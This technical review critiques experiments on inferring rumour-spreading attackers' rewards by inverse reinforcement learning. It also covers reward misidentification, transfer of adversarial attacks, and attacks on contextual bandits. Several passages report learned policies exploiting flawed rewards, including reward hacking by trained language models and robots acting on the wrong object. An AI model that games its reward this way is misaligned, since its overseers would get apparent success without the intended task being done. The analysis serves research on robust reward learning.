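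For each attack, the defender received the one to three most effective examples, each with either 5 or 20 added links. The score is the fall in the detector's rumour probability, summed over all the rumours the attacker wanted to hide. The table compares the captured attacks with attackers reconstructed by three methods: Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method, plain maximum-entropy IRL and MoE-BiEntIRL. The last column gives MoE-BiEntIRL's score divided by the captured attacks' score.

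| Data and links | Attack | Captured attacks | Maximum margin | Plain maximum entropy | MoE-BiEntIRL | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo, 5 | AdRumor-RL | 4.877 | 0.788 | 4.770 | 4.990 | 102% |
| Weibo, 5 | PR-BCD | 4.865 | 1.275 | 4.650 | 4.989 | 103% |
| Weibo, 5 | PageRank | 3.000 | 0.850 | 5.000 | 4.860 | 162% |
| Weibo, 5 | GC-RWCS | 3.000 | 0.763 | 4.950 | 4.900 | 163% |
| Weibo, 20 | AdRumor-RL | 19.854 | 3.066 | 19.749 | 19.936 | 100% |
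| Weibo, 20 | PR-BCD | 19.521 | 1.142 | 19.030 | 19.876 | 102% |
| Weibo, 20 | PageRank | 5.449 | 0.030 | 19.830 | 19.970 | 366% |
| Weibo, 20 | GC-RWCS | 5.160 | 0.040 | 20.000 | 19.700 | 382% |
| Pheme, 5 | AdRumor-RL | 5.947 | 3.387 | 0.018 | 4.965 | 83% |
| Pheme, 5 | PR-BCD | 4.804 | 1.788 | 0.000 | 2.205 | 46% |
| Pheme, 5 | PageRank | 2.991 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.488 | 50% |
| Pheme, 5 | GC-RWCS | 3.990 | 0.000 | 0.062 | 2.105 | 53% |

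The Pheme results are the best evidence of this sensitivity. MoE-BiEntIRL recovers 83 per cent of the effect of AdRumor-RL, the only attacker whose features the defender shares, and about half of the effect of the other three. The maximum-margin method shows a similar pattern, recovering 57 per cent for AdRumor-RL, 37 per cent for PR-BCD and nothing for the other two.

### Why the Pheme pattern has other explanations

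On Pheme, plain maximum-entropy IRL does poorly even on AdRumor-RL, where there is no feature mismatch. It scores 0.018, while the captured attacks score 5.947. Something other than mismatch therefore stops the plain method from working on Pheme, and the same cause could explain its failures on the other three attacks. Lyu and colleagues say only that the poor results show how difficult it is to recover a policy.

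The matched attacker has other advantages. AdRumor-RL and the defender's new attacker both score links with a linear function learned by the same algorithm, LinUCB. AdRumor-RL's captured attacks are the strongest on Pheme, so replaying them exposes the new attacker to the most effective links. Any of these advantages could raise the matched attacker's score, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of shared features.

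The PageRank attack is also a poor example of mismatch. It selects users and messages by influence, then links either rumours to normal users or other messages to malicious users. The defender's features include influence and whether a node is a rumour or a malicious author, so they seem to cover most of what the attack uses. PR-BCD uses the detector's internal workings, which the defender's features do not record. If mismatch were the main cause of the results, the defender should reconstruct PageRank much better than PR-BCD, but the shares are 50 per cent for PageRank and 46 per cent for PR-BCD.

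The comparison also puts the new attacker at a disadvantage. The captured attacks are the best one to three of their kind, while the new attacker's score is an average over its last 100 training episodes. Even a perfect reconstruction could therefore score below 100 per cent, and the gap could be larger for attacks whose results vary more between attempts.

Lyu and colleagues give no error bars, so the difference between 83 and about 50 per cent could partly reflect chance. They say error bars would have required too much computation. But they report an average time of 0.81 per episode for their method on Pheme, apparently in seconds. At that speed, a run of 1,000 episodes takes about 14 minutes, and ten runs for each of the four attacks would take about nine hours on one machine. They did not release their code, which makes it harder for others to do these runs.

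### What the Weibo results show

On Weibo, feature mismatch barely reduces the effect of the reconstructed attacks. With five links, plain maximum-entropy IRL reaches 98 per cent of the captured attacks' effect for AdRumor-RL and 96 per cent for PR-BCD, and with 20 links it reaches 99 and 97 per cent. MoE-BiEntIRL slightly exceeds the captured attacks' effect in all four cases. The maximum-margin method does badly throughout on Weibo. With five links, it reaches 16 per cent for the matched attacker and 25 to 28 per cent for the others.

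These results don't refute the claim, because the score seems to have reached a ceiling. Both maximum-entropy methods score close to one point per link, whichever attack they learn from. A rumour can contribute at most one point, when its probability falls from 1 to 0. A program that hides a new, confidently detected rumour with each link would get about the same score. Many different rewards could lead to that behaviour, so the score can't show whether the defender inferred the right one.

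The results for PageRank and GC-RWCS suggest that the reconstructions often didn't copy the original attackers faithfully. With 20 links, the captured attacks score 5.449 and 5.160, while the reconstructions score almost 20. A faithful copy would also score about 5. The reconstructed attackers are far more effective, so they must be choosing different links. One possible reason is that the defender's features include the detector's rumour probabilities, which let the reconstructed attacker target the most suspicious rumours even if the original attacker used only influence.

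Lyu and colleagues count these results as successes, which is reasonable if the platform only wants strong attacks for training its detector. But the platform has not learned what the original attackers wanted, and it can't use the new attackers to predict which accounts the original ones will choose next.

The experiment measures a different kind of sensitivity from the one in the claim. It records the damage done by a policy trained on the inferred reward, partly with the help of replays, and doesn't compare inferred weights with true weights. That comparison would be impossible for three of the four attacks, because they don't use a linear reward on features of this kind. The experiment also compares one attacker that has the defender's features with three that work in entirely different ways, so it doesn't test the effect of the "minor discrepancies" in the claim.

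### The corrections were tested without a mismatch

To test the two corrections, Lyu and colleagues ran MoE-BiEntIRL without the bidirectional update, then without either correction. They conclude from the learning curves that both help, especially when the policy is hard to reconstruct.

But Lyu and colleagues did this only for AdRumor-RL, whose features the defender already has, so the benefit must come from something other than correcting a difference between f and f′. Replaying successful actions can help the new attacker find good links sooner, and they say the replays speed up exploration. They also intended the bidirectional update to reduce errors from sampling the alternatives, and those errors occur even when the features match.

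The experiment would show that the corrections reduce the effect of mismatch only if they helped more with mismatched features than with matched ones. The comparison between plain maximum-entropy IRL and the full method can't show this either, because the full method also adds the mixture of reward functions. On Pheme, the full method gains 4.95 points for AdRumor-RL and between 1.49 and 2.21 for the other attacks.

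### Many weights and few captured actions

The defender has to infer many weights from very little data. Each community has 33 features and each node has 25, counting average, maximum and minimum values separately. Choosing a source community therefore involves 33 weights, choosing a destination another 33, and choosing a node pair about 50. Every additional reward function in the mixture adds as many again.

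One to three captured attacks of five links each provide only 5 to 15 examples of each choice, and the same number of 20-link attacks provides 20 to 60. The 100 alternatives per example show the defender what else was available, but they don't add new choices by the attacker.

With so little data, sampling error could be much larger than an error from feature mismatch. In the three-account example, 15 captured choices would give each weight a standard error of about 5 even with exact features, whereas misreading Q's activity as 1.05 moved each weight by only 1. The rumour features may be better conditioned than those in that example, but Lyu and colleagues do not report the covariance needed to check.

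Apart from the effect of an exploration bonus, AdRumor-RL always adds the link with the highest score. Its true weights therefore rank each captured action first, and scaling up all the weights together always makes those actions more probable under the maximum-entropy model, so the likelihood has no maximum. The size of the fitted weights then depends on when the program stops, and only their relative sizes can be meaningful.

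### The one comparison of weights

Lyu and colleagues made one comparison that concerns the weights. For attacks with five links on Weibo, they compared the eight most important features for AdRumor-RL's choice of source community with the top eight in the inferred reward. They did the same for the destination community.

| Choice | In both lists | Only in AdRumor-RL's list | Only in the inferred reward's list |
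|---|---|---|---|
| Source community | Number of nodes, number of links, maximum rumour probability of targets, share of commenters connected to rumours | Average degree, share of authors, average rumour probability of targets, minimum author influence | Maximum degree, share of messages, maximum rumour influence, share of comments |
| Destination community | Average, maximum and minimum user influence; average, maximum and minimum author influence | Average rumour probability of targets, share of rumours | Average and maximum influence of non-rumours |

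The lists share four of eight features for the source and six of eight for the destination. Two lists of eight chosen at random from 33 features would share about two, so the inferred reward has probably captured some real information. Lyu and colleagues count more matches because they treat the average, maximum and minimum of the same quantity as one feature.

The agreement for the destination is weaker than it looks. All six shared features measure the influence of users or authors, and authors are themselves users. The features probably rise and fall together, so a list that includes one is likely to include the others. The match may show only that both the attacker and the inferred reward put weight on influential communities.

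The lists also omit the signs and sizes of the weights. In the three-account example, the fitted weights of (12, −10) would put both influence and activity among the important features, just as the true weights of (1, 1) do. An analyst who saw only the list would miss that the inferred reward heavily penalizes activity, which the true reward favors.

Since the defender's features match AdRumor-RL's, these lists don't test the effect of mismatch. They do suggest that even under favourable conditions, the defender only partly recovers the attacker's motives. Evidence for the sensitivity claim would have to show that mismatched features make this recovery worse.

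### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would keep the attacker fixed and change only the defender's features. The researchers could choose the attacker's weights on AdRumor-RL's features themselves. The attacker should pick links with probabilities given by the maximum-entropy model, so that it sometimes picks a lower-scoring link and the likelihood has a maximum. The researchers would record several thousand of its choices to keep the sampling error small, and fit one reward function by plain maximum-entropy IRL without replays.

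They would then repeat the fit on the same choices with different versions of the features:

- the exact features, to measure the error that remains without a mismatch
- an invertible linear mixture of the features, which should leave every prediction unchanged
- the exact features plus random errors of, say, 1, 5 and 10 per cent of each feature's range
- features computed from only the part of the network that the attacker can see, while the attacker uses the whole network, or the reverse
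- the exact features with one group removed, such as everything about influence

The partial view is perhaps the most realistic of these. In the 2024 paper's threat model, attackers see only some of the nodes, yet Lyu and colleagues describe AdRumor-RL as having complete feature knowledge. A partial view would also produce systematic errors, which can do more damage than random ones.

For each version, the researchers should measure how far the weights move, how well the model predicts choices in communities it has not seen, and how much damage a newly trained attacker does. For the linear mixture, they would first have to convert the weights back to the original features. They should also report the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, because the earlier bound then limits the weight error for small feature errors.

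The claim would gain support if feature errors of a few per cent changed the weights much more than repeated runs do. If the weights hardly changed, the claim would be wrong for these features. If the weights changed but the predictions for new communities stayed accurate, mismatch would matter to an analyst who wants to explain an attack, but much less to a platform that wants to generate more attacks.

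Repeating the fits with 5, 15 and 60 captured choices would show whether mismatch still matters when data are as scarce as in the 2024 experiment. Adding the two corrections to both the matched and the mismatched fits would show whether they counter mismatch or simply help the new attacker learn.

### Later work on inferring attackers' rewards

Two papers from 2025 and 2026 apply IRL to attackers, but neither varies the features. In the security experiment of *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, an attacker tries to compromise nodes in a randomly generated network. At each step the attacker picks one connection to attack and the defender picks one to block, and each connection has a cost for both sides. The method assumes the game is fully observed, which the paper lists as a limitation. The method therefore doesn't cover a platform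 that cannot see what the attacker saw.

Shinde and Doshi had more data per weight than Lyu and colleagues, with six weights and between 7 and 55 actions per attack. But their main measure of error would not reveal a feature mismatch. It compares the value of the attacker's observed actions with the value of the learned policy's actions, and calculates both using the learned reward, so wrong features would affect both values.

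Their model would still be a convenient place to start testing the claim, because its hand-picked features are easy to change. For example, connecting to the attacker's control server counts only towards attributability. Such a connection can also give an attacker away, so another analyst might reasonably count it towards discoverability too. Refitting the six attacks with that one entry changed would show whether the inferred order of preferences depends on it.

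## When does a wrong reward also give a wrong policy?

A platform that has inferred an attacker's reward usually turns it into a policy, either to generate new attacks or to predict the real attacker's next choice. An almost correct reward can produce the wrong policy, even in cases where badly wrong weights would produce the right one. The result depends on how close the competing actions are in value and on whether the policy uses actions that the captured attacks did not cover.

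### Clear winners and near-ties

Suppose an attacker has weights of (1, 1) on influence and activity, and must choose between account A, with features (0.9, 0.8), and account B, with features (0.4, 0.3). A has more of both features, so it earns a higher reward under any pair of positive weights. A platform that inferred weights of (10, 0.1) would be wrong by a factor of ten on each weight, but would still correctly conclude that A is better. In general, inferred weights θ̂ leave the best action a* unchanged if θ̂ᵀ(f(a*) − f(b)) > 0 for every other available action b.

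The inferred weights would still exaggerate how often the attacker picks A, at 99 per cent instead of 73 in the maximum-entropy model.

Suppose two accounts are worth 2.00 and 1.96 to the attacker, and the platform undervalues the first by 0.03 and overvalues the second by 0.03. It infers rewards of 1.97 and 1.99, which reverses their order. A new attacker trained to maximise this inferred reward will always pick the second account, while a real attacker that maximises its own reward will always pick the first. However, the new attacker loses only 0.04 of the true reward per choice.

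Small reward errors would hardly change the behaviour of an attacker that follows the maximum-entropy model, because an error of at most ε in every reward changes each probability by a factor of at most exp(2ε). But Lyu and colleagues' defender trains a new attacker that looks for the link with the highest score, and a small error can change which link that is when the top scores are nearly tied.

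Near-ties are also common when there are many actions. If 10,001 accounts have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbouring accounts differ by 0.0001. An error of up to 0.001 in each reward could put any of about twenty accounts at the top, although choosing the wrong one would lower the true reward by at most 0.002. A platform that needs to predict which account the attacker will choose next therefore needs a much more accurate reward than one that only needs to model attacks of about the right strength.

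### The most that a wrong reward can cost

A standard bound limits the loss when an attacker acts over many steps. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the inferred one. V_r(π) is the total reward r that a policy π collects on average, where each further step multiplies the reward by another factor of γ, the discount factor. Suppose r and r̂ differ by at most ε for every state and action. Then any policy's total under r differs from its total under r̂ by at most

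ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

Let π* be the best policy under r, and π̂ the best policy under r̂. Using this limit twice gives

V_r(π*) ≤ V_r̂(π*) + ε/(1−γ)
≤ V_r̂(π̂) + ε/(1−γ)
≤ V_r(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ)

The middle step holds because π̂ does at least as well as π* under r̂. So an attacker that optimises the wrong reward loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in true value.

For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1. No policy can collect more than 10 in total, so the loss is at most a tenth of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the loss bound and the maximum total are both ten times as large. The loss can reach its bound when the inferred rewards are tied. If two actions are worth 0.55 and 0.45 at every step and the platform estimates both at 0.5, a new attacker that always takes the worse one loses 0.1 per step, or 1 in total with γ = 0.9.

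By the same reasoning, the best policy stays the same under the inferred reward if, in every state, the best action's total value exceeds the next best action's by more than 2ε/(1−γ).

For a feature mismatch, ε has to compare the attacker's true reward, θ*ᵀf′, with the platform's inferred reward, θ̂ᵀf, so it includes errors in both the weights and the features, which can cancel. In the three-account example, the platform misread one account's activity and inferred one weight at twice its true value, but ε was still zero on the captured accounts.

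### Why a good fit to captured attacks is not enough

The bound requires the error to be small everywhere because its proof compares the two rewards along two different policies. The first step uses the real attacker's policy, which the captured attacks cover. The last step uses the new attacker's policy, which may include actions that appear in no captured attack, and the inferred reward could be wrong by any amount for those actions. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for the highest inferred reward, and so tends to find actions whose inferred reward is too high.

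A low average error in the inferred reward gives little protection against a wrong policy. Suppose the platform's inferred reward has an average error of 0.001 across 10,000 possible links. The reward might be exact for 9,999 of them and 10 too high for the last. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 5, the new attacker would choose that one link every time, and each choice could earn as much as 5 less than the best link would.

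Maximum-entropy IRL guards against some errors of this kind because its likelihood includes actions the attacker could have taken but didn't. If a reward made the model give half of the probability each time to a link that the attacker never added, the chance of fifty captured choices without that link would be less than one in 10¹⁵, so the fit would reject that reward. But this only works for actions that were available at the time and included in the fit. Lyu and colleagues' method uses just 100 alternatives for each captured action, and a new account may have a combination of features that none of those alternatives had.

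### When actions have different consequences

New conditions can also change what familiar actions do. A platform may alter its moderation rules, or train its new attacker in a simulator that behaves slightly differently from the real network. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for multi-step maximum-entropy IRL in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. Their learner sees how often an expert visits each state, and looks for a policy that matches those frequencies in the learner's own environment. The rewards depend only on the state.

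They measure the mismatch, d, by adding up the differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities and taking the largest total for any state and action. It runs from 0 to 2. Let π₁ be the policy the learner would get from an expert in its own environment, and π₂ the policy it gets from an expert in the other one. The difference in their true value is at most

γ R_max d / (1−γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size.

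A three-state example shows where the loss comes from. The starting state has a reward of 0 and leads to either a good state with a reward of 1 per step or a bad state with a reward of −1 per step, both permanent. In the expert's environment, the first action reaches the good state 90 per cent of the time and the bad state otherwise. The second action always leads to the bad state, so the expert always takes the first. In the learner's environment, the first action always reaches the good state. To end up in the bad state as often as the expert did, the learner has to choose the second action 10 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted return is then 7.2 instead of the 9 it could have had.

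This example only partly supports Viano and colleagues' description of their bound as tight. With a mismatch of 0.2, the bound allows a loss of 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. Both the loss and the bound grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the loss grows with 1/(1−γ) and the bound with 1/(1−γ)². The bound also gives the learner no information here, because the best and worst totals are 9 and −9, so no loss can exceed 18.

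In this example the policy is wrong but the inferred reward is still usable. The learner visits the good state more often than the bad one, so its inferred reward ranks the good state higher. If it maximised that reward instead of copying the expert's visits, it would always take the first action and lose nothing. But if the first action fails 60 per cent of the time for the expert, the expert still prefers it but usually ends up in the bad state, so the learner infers that the bad state is better. Maximising the inferred reward would then give a total of −9. A platform could make the same mistake if it saw only where an attacker's links ended up and did not know how many attempts had failed.

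Viano and colleagues ran experiments on four grids with linear rewards and a fifth with a non-linear reward. In each, a move had some chance of sending the agent to a random cell. They varied this chance from 0 to 20 per cent for the expert and from 0 to 10 per cent for the learner. The standard method's return fell as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, but generally stayed stable when the expert's environment was less noisy. Their bound is too loose to predict the size of the fall. On the first grid, with γ = 0.99 and a largest penalty of 100, a 5 per cent difference in noise gives a limit of about 99,000, although the total reward can only lie between −10,000 and 0.

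They also tested a robust version, which assumes that an opponent sometimes takes over the learner's move and makes the worst choice. In the three-state example, an opponent who takes over 10 per cent of the time accounts for all the expert's failures, so the learner can always take the first action itself. In the grids, this version held up better as the expert's noise rose, though it sometimes did slightly worse at low noise. The main plots use whichever opponent strength performed best, which a learner would not know in advance.

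The learner had exact features in these experiments, so they show that a policy can fail in a new environment even without feature mismatch. If the features are also wrong, the two errors may add up or partly cancel.

### When the demonstrator pictures the world differently

A demonstrator may also act on a simplified picture of its surroundings. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she does not know it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

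They tested this with Bayesian IRL, which calculates the probability of each possible reward given the observed path. Their three grids contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and solid blocks with light-coloured notches that people could walk through. The simulated demonstrators preferred one goal or the other, and either knew the notches were passable or treated every block as entirely solid. One version of IRL assumed that every demonstrator knew the notches were passable, while a second inferred both the demonstrator's reward and whether it knew this.

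The two versions did about equally well except when the demonstrator preferred pink but did not understand the notches. That demonstrator could reach pink in only one of the three grids and settled for yellow in the others. The first version confidently inferred that yellow had the higher reward, and the second correctly inferred pink. Rane and colleagues did not train a policy on either result, but an assistant that knew about the notches and used the first version's reward would take this person to the wrong goal even when both were within reach.

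They also asked 100 people to judge the same paths. In the difficult case, 70 per cent correctly identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the second version of IRL and 0.76 with the first, but each correlation is based on only four points. The researchers also told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches and asked them directly whether each walker had, a hint that real observers may not get. The second version of IRL had a similar advantage, since the researchers had built in the one misunderstanding it needed to consider.

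The mismatch in this study is in which moves the demonstrator thinks are possible, not between f and f′. But a rumour spreader can be in Alice's position. If it doesn't know that an influential community accepts links from outsiders, it will pass that community over, and the platform may infer that it avoids influence. Predictions based on that inference will fail once the spreader learns that the community accepts those links.

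### Confounded and missing features

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) changed the features given to a learner and measured the effect on the final policy. Instead of IRL, they used preference comparisons, where the learner was given pairs of recorded behaviours labelled to show which was better. It then fitted a neural network reward using the two-action case of the maximum-entropy model.

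In the three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Tien and colleagues knew the true rewards and used them to label 52,326 comparisons per task. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs. The last column of the table gives the learned reward's scores for these two policies.

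| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's scores for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The learned rewards nearly always agreed with the labels, but two of the three policies almost never succeeded. The last column shows that training worked, because each policy scored higher on the learned reward than the successful policy did. The failures must therefore come from the learned reward.

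In the feeding task, most recorded behaviours approached the patient from the front. The learned reward therefore favoured a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. This worked almost as well as the absolute distance on the recorded behaviours, but the new policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of reliance on a misleading correlation "reward confusion". The earlier example of a platform that rewards followers when the attacker cares about comments has the same problem.

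Tien and colleagues then varied the features directly. In the reaching task, joint angles and speeds did not affect the true reward, but high speeds were slightly more common in good behaviours. The learned reward favoured speed, and the arm folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the policy, and keeping more of them made it worse. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the signed distance that caused the problem was a relevant feature.

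In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the learner could see the spoon but not the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food. The learner needed to see the food to infer the right reward, even though the robot could evidently do the task without seeing it. A platform could face the same difficulty if it lacked a feature that the attacker used, even if its new attacker could succeed without that feature.

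The scratching task shows that a surrogate can contain all the necessary information and still be hard to use. The learner had every measurement needed to tell whether the robot had scratched the itch, but more data and larger networks did not produce a successful policy. Adding a single feature that recorded a successful scratch greatly improved performance.

Tien and colleagues also added noise to the labels and measured how far the learned rewards were from the true ones. They used EPIC, a distance that, like STARC, ignores some changes that do not affect how a reward ranks policies. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the truth than those learned from clean labels on the states in the training data, but farther from it on the states that the new policies visited. A defender who measured the error only on captured attacks could therefore pick the worse of two rewards.

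These experiments are strong evidence that a missing or irrelevant feature can ruin a policy, but weaker evidence about the effect of slightly wrong feature values, which Tien and colleagues did not test. The learned rewards were also neural networks, and a linear reward with a few features can go wrong in fewer ways outside the training data.

### Training a new policy from scratch

Researchers often train a reward and a policy together, so the reward keeps receiving corrections on whatever the policy currently does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward learned from preferences can work in that setting but fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and the behaviours in the data. This matters for a platform that infers a reward from a few attacks and then trains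 a new attacker on it.

Such failures can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from an imperfect reward and uses preferences to learn a correction. Policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the pandemic simulation, longer training improved the result. However, the amount of training used while learning the correction could affect whether the corrected reward still produced good policies under longer optimisation.

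Whether a wrong reward also gives a wrong policy may depend partly on where the reward is accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) tested rewards for training language models. Rewards that were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on those of the model being trained trained that model poorly and tended to make it exploit their errors. Accuracy alone also did not predict how fast a model improved. The spread of the rewards across the model's own answers predicted this better, since a reward that gives nearly the same score to every answer barely indicates which answers are better.

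*CriticHack* (2026) reports a related failure in robots whose rewards come from images. The rewards distinguished success from failure, and the robots succeeded more often as training went on, but they also acted on the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low. Moving the wrong object looked like progress, so it scored higher than competing attempts, and training reinforced it along with the real successes. The researchers then changed the reward's input, scoring each attempt on images that showed the objects not named in the instruction back in their original places. The increase in wrong-object failures disappeared. This is direct evidence that changing the representation can change the resulting policy, although here too nobody had inferred the reward from an expert's actions.

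### Fitting the data or fitting the task

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that IRL puts too much emphasis on finding the one reward that best fits the demonstrations. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies, and call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Such a reward can differ greatly from the expert's, and the expert doesn't have to be optimal under it.

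The demonstrations don't determine which rewards are task-aligned, so their method considers every reward that fits them nearly as well as the best one does. It then looks for the policy whose largest loss under any of these rewards is smallest. Suppose two rewards fit the captured attacks about equally well. The first assigns accounts A, B and C values of 10, 0 and 7, and the second assigns them 0, 10 and 7. Always choosing A loses nothing under the first reward but 10 under the second. Always choosing C loses 3 under either, so the method chooses C.

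Zhou and Li tested this with IRL-based imitation, in which the learner infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy on it. In two maze tasks where the agent could see only a small area ahead, their method learned good policies from ten demonstrations. With only one demonstration, the method learned with much less training than the standard method it built on. It also beat the alternatives when they used ten demonstrations from one maze to train policies in three others. In four robot-control tasks, adding it to an existing method raised the average score in three (from 80.8 to 92.9, from 113.3 to 121 and from 106.9 to 111.2) and left the fourth unchanged. These averages cover only four runs each, and in the task with the largest gain the existing method's scores had a spread of 17.6. None of the tests gave the expert and the learner different features.

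A policy that does well under every plausible reward is useful to a platform that wants strong attacks to train its detector on, but much less useful for predicting what an attacker will do. In the example with three accounts, neither possible attacker would ever choose C.

The method's guarantee also requires at least one candidate reward to be task-aligned, and there may be none if the platform's features leave out something the attacker used. A slight distortion is easier to handle. When the platform misread account Q's activity, the true weights fitted the captured choices only about 0.0003 per choice worse than the inferred weights of (0, 2). A platform that kept every reward within that margin would keep the true one, but it would also keep weights of about (−1, 3), so it could not tell whether the attacker likes or dislikes influence.

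## What does feature mismatch do to the transfer of attacks and defences?

A platform that trains a new attacker on an inferred reward usually wants to build a detector that stops real attackers. Whether this works is a matter of transfer, meaning whether an attack or defence built with one model works against another model or attacker. It involves three separate questions:

- Does an attack built on a surrogate work on the real target?
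- Does the reconstructed attacker resemble the real one?
- Does a defence trained on reconstructed attacks stop real ones?

Reconstructed attacks that succeed against a detector don't necessarily resemble the real attacks, and training on them doesn't necessarily stop the real attacker. Suppose a detector underestimates the probability that a message is a rumour if an influential account links to the message or if the message belongs to a large community. The real attacker exploits only influence, while the platform's reconstructed attacker exploits only community size. The reconstructed attacks succeed, but they don't resemble the real ones, and a detector retrained on them may still miss the real attacker. The retraining could also happen to fix both weaknesses, and the defence would then work even though the reconstruction was wrong.

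### Why attacks transfer between models

An attacker who cannot see the target model can train a surrogate and build an attack against it, hoping that the attack also works on the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) analyses when such attacks transfer.

The main idea needs only a first-order calculation. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the input increases the target's error fastest, and let ĝ be the same gradient for the surrogate. An attacker who moves the input a small distance d along ĝ raises the target's loss by about

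d ‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between g and ĝ. With full knowledge of the target, the attacker would have moved along g and raised the loss by d‖g‖. The attack therefore keeps a share cos φ of its possible effect. It transfers well if the surrogate and the target respond to the same directions.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify, the size of the target's gradient and how closely it aligns with the surrogate's. The third is how irregular the surrogate's loss is. An irregular loss can lead the attacker to an input that works only because of a quirk in that surrogate, and such an attack may fail even on the same kind of model trained on different data. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, simpler surrogates typically produced attacks that transferred better.

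The formula also helps explain why attacks that fool the surrogate by a wide margin transfer better than attacks that barely fool it. If cos φ is 0.8, an attack that just crosses the surrogate's threshold has four-fifths as much effect on a target with the same threshold and gradient size, so it doesn't cross the target's threshold.

Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's input features. For images, the attacker's model and the target's model read the same pixels. The attacker may have different training data and a different type of model, but there is no feature mismatch.

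### What changes when the features differ

The same calculation shows what a mismatch would do. Suppose a recommendation program chooses among the three accounts in the earlier example, with weights of (1, 1) on influence and activity. An outsider infers these weights from the program's choices but misreads account Q's activity. To make the program choose an account more often, the outsider then changes that account's features slightly in the direction the inferred weights favour.

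| Outsider's reading of 1.1 | Inferred weights | Share of the possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | (1.33, 0.67) | 95% |
| 1.05 | (0, 2) | 71% |
| 1.01 | (−8, 10) | 11% |
| 0.99 | (12, −10) | 9% |

Every row reproduces the program's observed choices perfectly, so a surrogate can predict its target without error and still be a poor guide to attacking it. This can happen when the attack moves an account in directions in which the observed accounts hardly varied.

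The loss disappears if the outsider can only make changes that resemble the observed variation. If influence and activity must rise by equal amounts, all four sets of weights predict the same effect on the account's score as the true weights. Realistic limits on an attacker can therefore make its attacks transfer better.

A mismatch that is harmless for prediction can still weaken an attack. In the earlier example, one side scores an account by its original posts and re-posts, with weights of 2 and 1, and the other infers weights of 2 on total posts and −1 on re-posts. The two scores always agree. But an attacker using the second set of features to find the most effective small change would add two total posts for every re-post it removes, which means adding three original posts. This raises the score by 5, while the best change of the same length in the target's features would raise it by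 7.1. The attacker loses 29 per cent of the possible effect because it measured the size of the change in its own features instead of the target's. If both sides measured size in the same way, for example by the number of links added, it would lose nothing.

With a lossy mismatch, the attacker cannot target the features it doesn't see. If its weights for all the other features are right, its attack achieves √(1−ρ²) of the possible effect, where ρ is the teaching risk defined by Haug and colleagues. For example, the attack achieves 80 per cent of the possible effect when the teaching risk is 0.6. An attack can therefore transfer fairly well even when the lack of those features would seriously mislead anyone trying to explain the target's behaviour.

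An attacker on a social graph adds whole links and cannot take arbitrarily small steps, so the gradient is only a rough guide. The attack transfers if the links that look best on the surrogate also rank highly on the target. Lyu and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their reconstructed attacker trains against the same detector that it attacks. The attacker's program reruns that detector after every added link to update its features.

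Their results suggest that an attacker may not need a surrogate of the detector. The PageRank attack follows a fixed rule, based on the influence of users and messages and on whether they are malicious users or rumours. With five links on the Weibo test data, it made an undefended detector misclassify about four more messages. PR-BCD, which has full access to the detector, added only two errors. Both numbers are small, and PR-BCD scored higher when Lyu and colleagues measured the fall in rumour probabilities on the training data, so which attack is stronger depends on the metric and the data.

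### An attacker that infers its victim's reward

An attacker can also use IRL to infer its victim's reward. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) studies victims that repeatedly choose among options, observe the reward of the option they chose and learn from it. Recommendation systems often work this way. The attacking program, AdvBandit, observes the true features of the options and the victim's choices, but not the rewards. It infers the victim's reward by maximum-entropy IRL and uses this estimate to decide how to alter the features that the victim sees.

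The main test used restaurant ratings from Yelp and a victim designed to resist corrupted inputs. In each of 5,000 rounds, the victim chose among ten restaurants, one with a reward of 1 and nine with a reward of 0. AdvBandit altered the inputs in 200 of those rounds. The victim's performance was measured by its regret, the total reward it lost compared with always choosing the best option, which here equals its number of wrong choices.

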